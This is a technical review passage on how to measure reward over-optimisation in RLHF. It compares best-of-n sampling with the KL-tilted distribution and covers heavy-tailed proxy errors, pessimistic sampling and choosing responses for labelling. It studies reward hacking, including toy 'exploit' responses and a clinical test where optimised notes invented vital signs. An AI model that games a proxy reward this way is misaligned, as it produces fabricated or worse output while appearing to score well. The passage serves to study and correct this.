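Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested two methods on a small example with 100 possible actions, of which two separate groups of 25 earned a reward. GRPO with a KL penalty covered both groups, as the tilt does. Self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that is given a correct answer, collapsed onto one group at every penalty they tried. They show that self-distillation has a different optimum, which favours responses resembling the sampled answers. The collapse therefore comes from that method's objective, and measuring the policy against the reward tilt would wrongly count it as an optimisation error.

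Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers little help in choosing settings such as the penalty weight. They also do not explain why average reward in real runs rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The tilts have this property in the simple case where base rewards follow a normal distribution. If the variance is σ², tilting raises the average by λσ² at a divergence of λ²σ²/2, so the gain is proportional to the square root of the divergence. This fits the observation but falls well short of showing that training passes through the tilts.

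### When the tilt is the target

The derivation requires Z to be finite, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) and *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* both state as an assumption. The assumption usually holds for text, because a length limit makes the number of possible responses finite, and Z is then finite if every response has a finite score. It can fail in theoretical models with unbounded rewards. If the share of base responses scoring above t falls as exp(−t), Z is finite only for λ below 1. If the tail is heavier than exponential, Z is infinite for every positive λ.

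A more common practical problem is not knowing λ. Notation varies between papers. Korbak and colleagues use β for the weight on the penalty, which is 1/λ, while Dandapanthula and colleagues use β for λ itself, so β = 0.1 means λ = 10 in the first convention and λ = 0.1 in the second. The scale of the reward also matters, because λ and r enter the formula only as the product λr. If the training code doubles every score before the update, an experimenter who uses the original scores must double λ to get the same target. Best-of-n avoids this scaling problem. When developers adjust the penalty during a run, or measure it from the latest model instead of the original one, no single λ describes the whole run.

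Some runs have no penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes PPO as one approximate optimiser of the penalised objective and notes that the optimum concentrates on the highest-scoring responses as the penalty weakens. In the toy example, the optimum without a penalty is 100% exploits, with a true reward of −2. An unpenalised run that stops early ends somewhere between the base model and that optimum, and its objective does not determine where.

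Nicolicioiu and colleagues still consider the tilt a reasonable model of such runs. Training starts from the base model and rarely continues to convergence, so the policy usually stays close to it. Closeness alone is weak support for the tilt, because very different distributions can be equally close to the base model. For example, the tilt with λ = 1.31 is as far from the base model as the toy policy is, but only 7.7% of the tilt's responses are exploits, less than half the policy's share.

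Without a known λ, the experimenter has to choose one that makes the tilt comparable with the policy. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) notes that, as λ varies, the tilts achieve the highest possible average proxy reward at each KL divergence from the base model. This makes the comparison sensible even when no KL penalty was applied. The property follows from the shortfall identity. If a policy and a tilt have the same divergence from the base model, the penalty terms cancel, and the policy's average proxy reward is lower than the tilt's by KL(π‖p*)/λ.

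Matching the toy policy on KL divergence gives λ = 1.31 and a proxy reward of 1.22, compared with the policy's 1.00. Matching on proxy reward gives λ = 1.11, with a divergence of 0.42 nats instead of the policy's 0.69, and 4.2% of that tilt's responses are exploits. The average true reward is about 0.75 under either tilt and 0.02 under the policy, so the choice of matching rule hardly affects the comparison here. Both matches show that the policy gained little reward for its divergence compared with a tilt. They don't show that training failed to meet its objective, since a tilted distribution is not the optimum when there is no KL penalty.

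### Tempering the base model

Wang and colleagues also study a variant that raises the base probabilities to a power α before tilting them:

p(y) ∝ p0(y)^α exp(λ r(y))

An α above 1 sharpens the base model towards its most probable responses, an α between 0 and 1 flattens it, and an α of 0 removes the base model's influence. Wang and colleagues show that this distribution is the optimum of the usual penalised objective with (α − 1) log p0(y) added to λr(y). Tempering therefore amounts to rewarding responses for being probable under the base model. If log p0 is the whole reward and λ = 1, the target is p0², which is an instance of the "power distribution" in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026).

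If each kind in the toy example is a single response, moving α from 1 to 2 at λ = 2 cuts exploits from 36% to 0.3% and raises the average true reward from 0.15 to 0.66. But this result depends on how the probability is divided among individual responses. With one response of each kind, squaring the base probabilities raises the ratio of ordinary responses to exploits from 700:1 to 490,000:1. If the ordinary responses instead come in 10,000 equally likely wordings and the exploit is a single fixed string, squaring lowers the ratio to 49:1, so tempering helps the exploit.

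Wang and colleagues temper the base model to get better answers. In a test on multiple-choice questions with images, they tuned α and λ on 200 questions with known answers, using proxies of varying accuracy. The best α was near zero when the proxy was highly accurate and larger when its accuracy was moderate. This tuning is useful for deployment, but it changes the reference distribution. The ordinary penalty corresponds to α = 1, so the distance between a policy trained with that penalty and a tempered tilt includes the difference between their objectives.

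Lowering the sampling temperature, as many developers do, doesn't produce the tempered distribution either. It sharpens each token's probabilities separately, while tempering sharpens the probabilities of whole responses. Suppose a response begins with A or B with equal probability, A has one possible continuation, and B has ten equally likely ones. Squaring the token probabilities leaves A and B at 50% each. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses gives A 91%, because B's probability is spread over ten responses. Tomihari and Sato show that correcting this difference requires information about the possible continuations, which the next-token probabilities alone don't contain. An experimenter who draws base samples at a reduced temperature is therefore tilting a different base model from the one in the formula, unless the training penalty used that same temperature.

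## The case for independent labels instead

Both references depend only on the base model and the proxy reward, not on the true reward. If the exploits in the toy example were brilliant answers with a true reward of 4 instead of −2, the best-of-16 distribution, the tilted distribution and a trained policy's distance from each would stay the same, even though optimising the proxy would now be the right thing to do. Comparing a policy with a reference therefore can't show whether the proxy is right, so someone has to judge the answers without using the proxy.

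The references can themselves be over-optimised, so a policy can match its reference exactly and still be worse than the base model, as the tilt at λ = 2 is. As n grows in the toy example, the average true reward of best-of-n rises from 0.35 to a peak of 1.73 at n = 51, then falls, and is below the base model's once n exceeds about 530. The average proxy reward keeps rising throughout, so an experimenter who sees only proxy scores cannot tell where the true reward starts to fall.

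### How reward error limits selection

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how well best-of-n can do with an imperfect reward model. Their results depend on the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's responses, ε², and on a measure of coverage, C. For a given policy, C is the ratio of the policy's probability to the base model's, averaged over the policy's own responses. A large C means poor coverage, and occurs when the policy favours responses that the base model rarely produces.

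By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the proxy's error on a policy's responses is at most √(Cε²). In the toy example, the proxy's error is 6 on exploits and zero on all other responses, so ε² is 0.001 × 36 = 0.036. The trained policy with 16.3% exploits has C = 27.3, so the average error on its responses is at most 0.99. The actual average is 0.98, close to this bound.

Huang and colleagues define regret as the gap between some better policy's average true reward and the method's, with no KL penalty. They prove that no method restricted to base samples and proxy scores can guarantee a regret below ¼√(Cε²), where C is calculated for the better policy and is at least 16. More computation cannot lower this limit, but a more accurate reward model or a base model with better coverage can.

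For best-of-n, once n is large enough for the draws to cover the better policy's responses, the regret is at most a constant times

R C log(R/ε²)/n + √(nε²)

where R is the highest possible reward. The first term falls with n because more draws give a better chance of including a response as good as the better policy's. The second term rises because best-of-n can make a response up to n times as likely. Its own C can therefore be as large as n, which allows an average error of √(nε²). So true reward can fall as n grows even if the reward model is accurate on nearly all base responses, because a large n reaches the rare responses where its errors are big. Huang and colleagues also construct problems in which the regret really does grow like the second term, so the term is not just a weakness of the proof.

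With the best choice of n, the regret shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithms, while the general limit shrinks in proportion to ε. When ε is 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, before constants. Best-of-n achieves the faster rate if no response is far more likely under the better policy than under the base model. These are worst-case results, and a particular case can be much milder. For best-of-16 in the toy example, the second term allows an average error of 0.76, but the actual error is 0.10.

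The argument for labels is that the best n depends on ε and C, and an experimenter can't work out ε from proxy scores. Estimating ε from a random sample of labelled base responses is also unreliable when the errors are rare. In the toy example, most samples of 500 would contain no exploit and give an estimate of zero.

### Holding selection back

Huang and colleagues propose an alternative to best-of-n that they call inference-time pessimism. It samples from the distribution

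p(y) = p0(y) × max(r(y) − τ, 0)/β

with the threshold τ set so that the probabilities sum to one. The ratio to the base probability grows in proportion to the reward, whereas under the tilt it grows exponentially. This distribution is the optimum of penalised training when the penalty is β times the χ² divergence, (C − 1)/2, instead of the KL divergence. With τ = 1 in the toy example, it produces 94% excellent responses and 6% exploits, for an average proxy reward of 2.12 and an average true reward of 1.77. The tilt with the same average proxy reward produces 30% exploits and has an average true reward of 0.33.

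The algorithm draws N base responses, finds τ from their scores, and accepts responses with a probability proportional to their weight. β controls how hard the method optimises, while N controls only how closely the samples follow the formula. With the right β, the regret is at most a constant times √(Cε²), which matches the general limit, and drawing more samples never weakens this guarantee. According to earlier work that Huang and colleagues cite, the tilted distribution can miss the guarantee at every strength. However, the experimenter still needs to know ε to choose the right β, which is about √(ε²/C). In the toy example, a β of 0.002 or less produces only exploits.

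In tests on questions with known answers, the benefit of the pessimistic method depended on the reward model. The base model was Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, a small open model, and best-of-n used 8,192 samples per question. With the smallest reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 5.6%, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest, best-of-n did slightly better, raising accuracy by 13.1% compared with 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were within statistical error. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because answers were either right or wrong, a case where best-of-n already achieves the faster rate. The comparison favoured their method, because they reported it at its best β but left n at the maximum.

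In *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2025) limit selection in a different way. They draw up to 128 responses and add to each one's score β times its average similarity to the others, as measured by a separate sentence-embedding model. When β is zero, this is ordinary best-of-n, and when β is very large, it selects the most typical response whatever its score. They prefer similarity to a KL term because KL divergence treats "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" as completely different responses. In most of their tests, a KL term did not improve on best-of-n.

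The three proxy reward models that Jinnai and colleagues used agreed only weakly with the gold model, with rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.40 on one set of prompts. In most settings, responses chosen with the similarity bonus scored lower than best-of-n responses on the proxy but higher on the gold model. Policies trained on preference pairs built from these choices also received higher gold scores than policies trained on best-of-n pairs. The best weight for the bonus, β, varied from 0.05 to 20 between proxies and prompt sets, so they tuned it with gold scores on 1,000 prompts, although ten were enough to beat best-of-n. The method therefore needs a few judgements from outside the proxy. It helps only when the proxy overrates unusual responses. If the base model often makes a mistake that the proxy rewards, the similarity bonus makes the problem worse.

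### Errors with heavy tails

Very large reward errors can make the KL penalty ineffective. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso) describes this for proxy rewards with a heavy tail, where the share of base responses above a given score falls more slowly than exponentially as the score rises. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) restates the result that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while keeping its KL divergence from the base model arbitrarily small.

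Suppose, for example, that a fraction 1/t³ of base responses have a proxy reward above t. One response in 10¹⁸ then scores above a million. A policy that samples from these top responses 0.1% of the time, and otherwise copies the base model, raises the average proxy reward by about 1,500, but its KL divergence from the base model is at most 0.001 × log(10¹⁸), or 0.041 nats. If true reward always lies between 0 and 1, the average true reward can change by at most 0.001, because 99.9% of the responses still come from the base model. With an exponential tail, the same construction would add about one nat of KL divergence for each point of proxy reward gained.

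With a tail this heavy, Z is infinite, so there is no tilted distribution to use as a reference. Real scores are finite, but a few extreme ones can have much the same effect.

Zhang and colleagues replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large probability ratios. The order α sets how much more, and at α = 2 the divergence equals log C. For the policy in the example it is 27.6 nats, so even a loose limit would rule the policy out. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a limit caps the gain in average proxy reward when the proxy reward's tail falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to scale. This condition covers heavy tails with θ below 1, but not the heavier tail in the example. At α = 2, the best policy under the limit has the same form as the pessimistic distribution of Huang and colleagues. For best-of-n, average proxy reward grows no faster than (log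 n)^(1/θ), so it can become large but is bounded for any given n. All of these bounds limit how far the proxy reward can inflate, but they don't establish whether true reward improves.

In their main language-model experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained the small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO. They deliberately gave the proxy reward a heavy tail by raising the size of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. Under a KL penalty, the gold score rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the base model. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it rose and levelled off. Part of this stability may come from stricter regularisation, because every penalty had the same weight and the Rényi divergence at these orders is never smaller than the KL divergence. The same pattern appeared in an adversarial test, where the policy's token sequences could score highly on a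 reward model even if they were nonsense as text. Popular open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so it is unclear how often this problem occurs in ordinary training.

Raising scores to a power doesn't change their order, so best-of-n would select the same responses in every version of the main experiment. Best-of-n would be a consistent reference across these runs, but it wouldn't show how the change in scale affects penalised training.

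### Choosing which responses to label

How well labels correct the proxy depends on which responses are labelled. In the toy example, labelling 100 base responses has a 9.5% chance of finding an exploit, while labelling 100 responses from the tilt at λ = 1 has a 95% chance. Dandapanthula and colleagues use this difference in their proposed method, envelope sampling. They label n responses drawn from a query distribution ρ, use the labels to correct the proxy r into a new reward r′, and only then optimise the policy against r′.

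Their bound on the regret, here again the shortfall on the penalised objective with true reward, is

regret ≤ (λ/2) × (coverage factor) × Var(h − r′)

The last factor is the recalibration error, the variance under ρ of the error that remains after the correction. It is a variance because a constant error doesn't affect the tilt. The coverage factor depends on all the tilts produced as the reward changes gradually from r′ to h. It is the largest ratio of a response's probability under any of these tilts to its probability under ρ. If one of the tilts favours a response that ρ almost never produces, the factor is huge, and a small recalibration error gives little reassurance.

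By the shortfall identity, the regret equals 1/λ times the KL divergence between the two ends of the path. That divergence equals λ² times the integral over the path of (1 − t) times the variance of h − r′ under the tilt at t. Each variance is at most the coverage factor times the variance of h − r′ under ρ, and the integral of 1 − t is one half.

The path depends on h, which nobody knows in advance. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore assume that h and r′ both lie within a set of rewards close to the proxy. For each response, they take the highest probability that any tilt in the set gives it, then scale these values to sum to one. No other query distribution has a smaller worst-case coverage factor than the resulting envelope distribution. Let E be the sum of the unscaled values. For any query distribution ρ that covers the same responses, the ratio of unscaled value to ρ averages E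 under ρ, so the largest ratio is at least E. Under the envelope distribution, every ratio is exactly E.

For a response with probability s under the proxy's tilt p*, the value before scaling is

s / (s + (1 − s) exp(−λσ))

where σ is the most by which a correction within the set can raise that response's reward relative to the rest. The envelope is therefore p* reweighted towards the responses that p* makes rare. This reweighting matters when the proxy underrates good, ordinary answers. The tilt avoids such answers, so labels on samples from p* alone would rarely reveal the mistake.

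One can sample from the envelope by drawing from p* and accepting rarer responses with higher probability. This can be slow. In one of the paper's small simulations, each accepted sample would take about 240,000 draws. Training a model with a bonus for rarity avoids the repeated draws, but Dandapanthula and colleagues have shown it working only in small settings where they could list every output. They also concede that one typically can't verify the assumption that true reward lies close to the proxy.

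The stylised model described earlier, in which the base model rarely gives bad outputs and the proxy overrates them, shows how many labels the method can save. Suppose there are K different bad outputs with a combined base probability of ε (here a probability, not a reward error), and each label corrects only the output it belongs to. Finding all of them is like the coupon collector problem. Sampling from the base model takes on the order of (K/ε) log K labels. Sampling from the envelope takes on the order of K log K, and no query distribution can do better than that. If ε is 1%, sampling from the envelope takes about a hundredth as many labels.

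The advantage of envelope sampling shrinks when there are many harmless rare outputs, because the envelope doesn't distinguish them from harmful ones. In a simulation with 17 outputs, 4 of them bad and equally overrated, envelope sampling had no advantage after 16 labels, although it removed nearly all the regret after 64. Free text has vastly more harmless rare outputs than this, too many to correct one at a time, so the reward model has to learn a general rule from the labels.

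### Clinical notes and trivia questions

A test on clinical notes used such general rules. The base model, Qwen3-4B, wrote notes from transcripts of conversations between doctors and patients. The proxy was Qwen3-8B with a rubric for completeness, which gave credit for recorded vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure. Optimising against this proxy rewarded notes with invented vital signs. A larger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, supplied the true reward in place of a physician. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the rubric after seeing eight notes with their proxy and true scores. The eight notes came from the base model in one arm of the experiment and from the envelope in the other. Dandapanthula and colleagues then trained the base model against each new rubric and averaged the results over three random seeds.

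| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained, rubric revised from base-model notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained, rubric revised from envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The 95% interval for the difference in quality between the two trained versions runs from 0.049 to 0.150. Completeness rose in both versions. The rubrics revised from envelope notes gave the lowest mark for any invented vital sign, while those revised from base-model notes only capped or reduced the mark. Quality rose by only 0.007 compared with the untrained model, so in this test eight well-chosen labels mainly prevented a loss of quality.

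The result is less informative about the envelope's reweighting, because Dandapanthula and colleagues set the sampler to accept about 80% of the notes from a model trained against the original rubric. At that rate, no note can become more than about 1.25 times as likely as under the trained model, so the envelope notes were close to a plain sample from it. They report that labelling plain samples also worked here and in the trivia test. The reweighting did better when the proxy overrated several rare outputs by different amounts.

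The trivia test used the 58 questions on which the tilt raised the share of wrong answers from 3.1% to 37.7%. Each question had two possible answers, giving 116 to label, and each label replaced the judge's score for an answer with its true reward. The error was still above 33% after 256 labels on answers sampled from the base model, but 256 labels on envelope samples reduced it to 2.1%, lower than before any optimisation. Half of the envelope samples were wrong answers, compared with about 3% of the base samples. Labelling all 116 answers took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the base model. Every distribution was computed exactly, so the difference comes entirely from which answers were labelled. However, the test is an easy case for the envelope because it has no harmless rare outputs that would use up labels.

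In both tests, the responses to label were chosen using the proxy's optimum or a model trained towards it. A reference distribution can therefore help find the proxy's errors when it is used to choose responses for labelling, but not when it is only compared with a policy.

### Why labels may not be enough

Independent labels have problems too. They are expensive. The clinical test used a model as its reference because physicians were not available to review thousands of notes. That model supplied both the labels and the final quality scores, so if it misses some kind of mistake, the results would not show it.

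Human judges also disagree. Jinnai and colleagues put the disagreement in real preference data at about 25%, and cite simulations in which that much label noise made best-of-n worse beyond n = 16. If a quarter of comparisons were flipped at random, the measured difference between two systems would halve, and detecting it would take about four times as many labels. More labels reduce random noise, but not a bias the judges share, such as a preference for long or confident answers.

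Even perfect labels on a policy's answers would only measure the harm. Separating the effect of training from that of the reward model also requires labelling samples from a reference distribution. With 200 labelled responses from the toy policy and 200 from the tilt at λ = 1, the standard errors on the two shares of exploits would be about 2.6 and 1.2 percentage points, small enough to detect the 13 points that training added. On proxy scores alone, the policy would look better than the tilt, because it averages 1.00 and the tilt averages 0.90.

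## Whether best-of-n and the tilted distribution agree

Best-of-n is easy to sample, and the tilted distribution is the optimum of KL-penalised training. If the two were the same, an experimenter could use best-of-n samples as samples from that optimum.

Both references multiply base probabilities by a factor that rises with proxy reward, so they agree if the factors agree. When every response is individually improbable, best-of-n multiplies the probability of y by nF(y)ⁿ⁻¹, where F(y) is the share of base responses that score no higher. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) rewrites this factor as an exponential:

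nFⁿ⁻¹ = n exp((n − 1) log F)

Best-of-n is therefore also a tilt, with strength n − 1, but it tilts by log F, which depends only on a response's rank. The tilted distribution uses the score r itself. The two match if log F is linear in r, at least over the responses that either reference favours. But log F cannot exceed zero, so it flattens among the best responses, however far apart their scores are.

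### Long responses

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, proved a form of agreement for long responses. They assume that the model draws each of a response's m tokens independently from one fixed distribution, and that the reward is a sum of bounded scores, one for each token. Two responses in which each token appears the same number of times therefore have the same probability and the same reward.

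The number of samples n grows exponentially with the response length m, as n = exp(mδ), where δ is a KL budget per token. A random response has a given set of token frequencies with probability roughly exp(−md), where d is the KL divergence of those frequencies from the base model's. Those frequencies will almost certainly appear among exp(mδ) draws if d is below δ, and almost certainly won't if d is above δ. Best-of-n keeps the highest-scoring response, so it finds the highest reward available within a KL limit of δ per token. The tilted distribution solves the same problem.

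To get from similar rewards to similar distributions, Yang and colleagues use a consequence of the shortfall identity. If a policy stays within a tilt's KL budget and its average reward is within ε of the tilt's, its KL divergence from the tilt is at most λε. Their theorem states that

KL(pₙ‖p*)/m → 0 as m → ∞

The match can be loose for short responses. Yang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with three possible tokens, responses of ten tokens and a budget of 0.11 nats per token, which gives n = 3. Best-of-3 is at most 0.43 nats from the base model, or 0.043 per token, which is less than half of the budget. The highest-scoring token fills 20% of positions under the base model, 39% under the tilt and at most 33% under best-of-3. Yang and colleagues nevertheless describe the average token frequencies of best-of-3 as remarkably close to the tilt's.

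Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, drop the assumption that tokens are independent. In their model, each token depends on a fixed window of earlier tokens, and the reward is a sum of scores for neighbouring windows. They prove the same limit for the same n. Their proof splits the divergence per token into three parts that tend to δ, −λs and log μ, which sum to zero. Here, s is the average reward per token under the tilt, and μ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities after multiplying each entry by exp(λ × its score).

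A language model with a limited context window formally fits this description. However, the theorem's limit concerns responses much longer than the stretch of text over which the opening still affects what the model writes, and an ordinary answer fits inside one window. The theorem also requires that the model can get from any window to any other, which rules out a token that ends the response.

The assumption about reward is harder to accept. If reward is a sum of bounded scores, a response needs many high-scoring tokens to reach an extreme total. But reward models score whole answers, and a single sentence, such as an apology, can inflate the score.

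### Per token and in total

Both theorems concern the divergence per token, so the total divergence can still grow, as long as it grows more slowly than the response length. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token comes to 5 nats over 500 tokens, which is as far as best-of-405 is from the base model. In their introduction, Yang and colleagues call the divergence between the two distributions "vanishingly small", which is more than the theorem establishes. The total is the relevant figure for a reference distribution, because experimenters compare whole responses.

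The limit also requires far more samples than anyone draws. With n = 1,000 and 500-token responses, best-of-n diverges from the base model by at most log n, or about 0.014 nats per token. A small per-token divergence from the tilted distribution is therefore no evidence that best-of-n resembles it.

A normally distributed reward shows how the two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose that proxy reward has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base model, and choose λ so that the tilt is as far from the base model as best-of-n:

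| | n = 16 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| KL from the base model (nats) | 1.84 | 5.91 |
| Average proxy reward, best-of-n | 1.77 | 3.24 |
| Average proxy reward, tilt | 1.92 | 3.44 |
| KL from best-of-n to the tilt (nats) | 0.29 | 0.67 |

The last row is λ times the difference in average reward. Best-of-n achieves 92% of the tilt's gain at n = 16 and 94% at n = 1,000, so the two nearly agree by this measure. But the total divergence between them more than doubles over the same range, and for very large n it grows slowly but without limit, like half of log log n.

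The same calculation applies if each token adds an independent, normally distributed score, although the theorem of Yang and colleagues does not strictly cover such scores because they are unbounded. With δ at 0.1 nats, the total divergence is 2.0 nats for a response of 1,000 tokens and 3.1 nats for one of 10,000, so the divergence per token falls from 0.0020 to 0.0003 nats.

The two distributions also differ among the highest scores, which the averages don't show. At n = 16, 1.9% of responses from the tilted distribution score above 4, compared with 0.05% from best-of-16. This difference matters if the reward model's errors are concentrated among the highest scores, but not if true reward equals a fixed multiple of proxy reward plus noise, because the same fraction of each distribution's proxy gain then carries over to true reward.

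### Exact agreement

Balasundaram and Rameshwar also worked out when the two references are identical, treating each response as a single outcome. Setting the two factors equal gives nFⁿ⁻¹ = exp(λr)/Z, and solving for F gives

F = exp(λ(r − b)/(n − 1)) for r ≤ b

where b is a constant. The reward must therefore have a ceiling, b, and the distance below the ceiling must follow an exponential distribution. Most responses then score close to the maximum, and a tail of bad ones trails off below. If half of the base responses are within 0.69 of the ceiling, best-of-16 is exactly the tilt with λ = 15, and best-of-1,000 is the tilt with λ = 999.

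Exact equality requires a continuous range of rewards, which no language model has. Balasundaram and Rameshwar therefore consider d equally likely responses whose scores follow the same curve. For n of at least 4, the total divergence is about n/(8(n − 2)d²), which is 0.000016 nats for n = 10 and d = 100. So when rewards follow this curve, the two distributions nearly agree even with a finite number of responses. They leave the case of other discrete distributions open.

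This result may explain the close agreement that Yang and colleagues found striking in an experiment with randomly generated base probabilities and rewards. With more than 1,000 possible outcomes, the total divergence of best-of-n from the tilt never exceeded 0.01 nats for any n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outcomes, it stayed below 0.5 nats. In their setup, the reward is the logarithm of a probability. If they made those probabilities by rescaling uniform random numbers to sum to one, the rewards had exactly the ceiling and exponential tail that exact agreement requires. Close agreement for such rewards is weak evidence that best-of-n and the tilt would agree for a learned reward model.

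### Win rate and average reward

Best-of-n has a stronger claim to be optimal when the goal is to win comparisons. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, looked for the policy with the highest win rate against the base model at a given KL divergence. When scores are distinct and responses individually improbable, a response beats a fresh base response with probability F(y), so the win rate is the average of F. Maximising it under a KL penalty is the same problem as penalised training with F in place of r. The solution is

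p(y) = p0(y) exp(cF(y))/Z

where c sets the strength. At the KL divergence of best-of-16, this policy wins 94.13% of comparisons, and best-of-16 wins 94.12%. The difference is largest at n = 2, where it is still less than one percentage point.

The total KL divergence from best-of-n to the win-rate optimum vanishes as n grows. It is about 0.002 nats at n = 16 and less than a millionth of a nat at n = 1,000. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar match for Best-of-Poisson, a variant that picks the number of samples at random: once rewards are converted to ranks, it has nearly the same average reward and KL divergence as the tilted distribution.

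Maximising win rate and maximising average reward lead to different reweightings because win rate doesn't depend on the size of a lead. Replacing a response that beats 99% of base responses with one that beats 99.9% adds 0.009 to the win rate, whether the score rises by 0.1 or by 10, while average reward reflects the whole rise. A policy that maximises win rate therefore gains little from concentrating on the few highest scores. At the KL divergence of best-of-16, the win-rate optimum makes no response more than about 17 times as likely as it is under the base model, which is close to best-of-16's own cap. The tilt by raw reward can increase a response's probability by a much larger factor.

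Which goal is right depends on whether the size of a score is meaningful. Gui and colleagues argue that preference judgements determine only how a reward orders responses, so averaging scores is hard to justify. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) also convert rewards to ranks when analysing soft best-of-n, a method that has both references as limiting cases. They point out that if the proxy is a strictly increasing function of true reward, best-of-n selects the best response even when the raw scores are far from correct.

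However, the standard rule for fitting reward models ties score differences to preference probabilities, so the differences are meaningful to the extent that the rule describes people's choices. Gui and colleagues accept that win rate is the wrong goal when rewards have an absolute scale, because a large win should then count differently from a narrow one.

The training target depends on what the training code optimised, so an experimenter can choose a reference without settling this dispute. If the developers converted scores to ranks within each prompt before training, best-of-n is almost exactly the training target at a matching strength. If they trained on raw scores with a KL penalty, the target is the distribution tilted by raw scores, even if the sizes of those scores are meaningless.

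### A rare response with a large score

The toy example has a large gap at the top of the reward scale, where exploits score 4 and the next-best responses score 2. Best-of-16 is 1.58 nats from the base model, and the tilt at the same distance has λ = 1.71:

| | Base model | Best-of-16 | Tilt, λ = 1.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 0.3% | 15.4% |
| Good | 25% | 43.7% | 30.5% |
| Excellent | 4.9% | 54.4% | 33.2% |
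| Exploit | 0.1% | 1.6% | 20.9% |
| Average proxy reward | 0.35 | 1.59 | 1.81 |
| Average true reward | 0.35 | 1.49 | 0.55 |

The tilt has the higher proxy reward, as it must at equal KL divergence, but its true reward is little more than a third of best-of-16's. Matching the two on proxy reward instead raises the tilt's true reward only to 0.66. Using the standard formula's upper bound of 1.84 nats would exaggerate the contrast, because a tilt with that KL divergence has λ = 1.80 and produces exploits 25% of the time.

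The KL divergence from best-of-16 to the tilt is 0.37 nats, not much more than the 0.29 nats in the normal case. The divergence is an average over best-of-16's responses, few of which are exploits, so it is barely affected by how common exploits are under the tilt. Two references can therefore be close in KL divergence and still have very different true rewards.

Changing the exploit's proxy reward while keeping it the highest shows how much depends on the size of the score. In each row below, λ keeps the tilt at 1.58 nats:

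| Exploit's proxy reward | λ | Exploits under the tilt | True reward of the tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.01 | 2.49 | 1.4% | 1.54 |
| 3 | 2.24 | 10.1% | 1.14 |
| 4 | 1.71 | 20.9% | 0.55 |
| 6 | 1.10 | 28.2% | 0.06 |

Best-of-16 produces 1.6% exploits and has a true reward of 1.49 in every row, because the ranks never change. When the exploit outscores excellent responses by only 0.01, the tilt multiplies their probabilities by almost the same factor and does slightly better than best-of-16. As the exploit's score rises, more and more of the tilt's proxy reward comes from exploits.

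This could lead an experimenter to blame the training procedure for exploits that are due entirely to the reward model and the chosen penalty. Suppose a policy trained at λ = 1.71 reaches the optimum exactly, so that 20.9% of its responses are exploits. That is thirteen times as many as in the best-of-16 reference.

The choice of reference matters less when the policy is much worse than both. Training appeared to damage the toy policy with 16.3% exploits, whether the reference was best-of-4 or the tilt.

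### When best-of-n can stand in for the tilt

The main threat to agreement is a gap between the highest scores that is large compared with 1/λ. If one response outscores another by g, the tilt multiplies its probability relative to the other by exp(λg), so a gap much smaller than 1/λ has little effect. In the toy example, 1/λ is 0.58 and exploits outscore excellent responses by 2, so the tilt multiplies the probability of exploits relative to excellent responses by about 31. Best-of-16 multiplies it by only 1.4.

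The two references are much less likely to disagree when the reward has a ceiling that many base responses reach. Suppose that a judge gives full marks to 10% of base responses. As selection gets stronger, both references end up producing only responses with full marks, in the same proportions as under the base model. The heavy-tailed rewards studied by Zhang and colleagues are the opposite extreme, because the tilted distribution may not exist for them even though best-of-n does.

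The two references can also disagree because prompts differ. Best-of-16 moves about 1.84 nats from the base model on every prompt, if scores are distinct and responses improbable. A tilt with a single λ moves further on prompts where scores vary more. For example, suppose two prompts have normally distributed rewards with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5. A tilt that averages 1.84 nats over the two moves 0.37 nats on the first and 3.30 on the second. It raises average proxy reward by 2.14, compared with 1.77 for best-of-16. Choosing n separately for each prompt removes most of this mismatch. In this example, the closest choices are n = 3 and n = 73. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* warns of a related mistake, pooling the responses to all prompts before tilting, which gives the same result as tilting each prompt separately only if Z is the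 same for every prompt.

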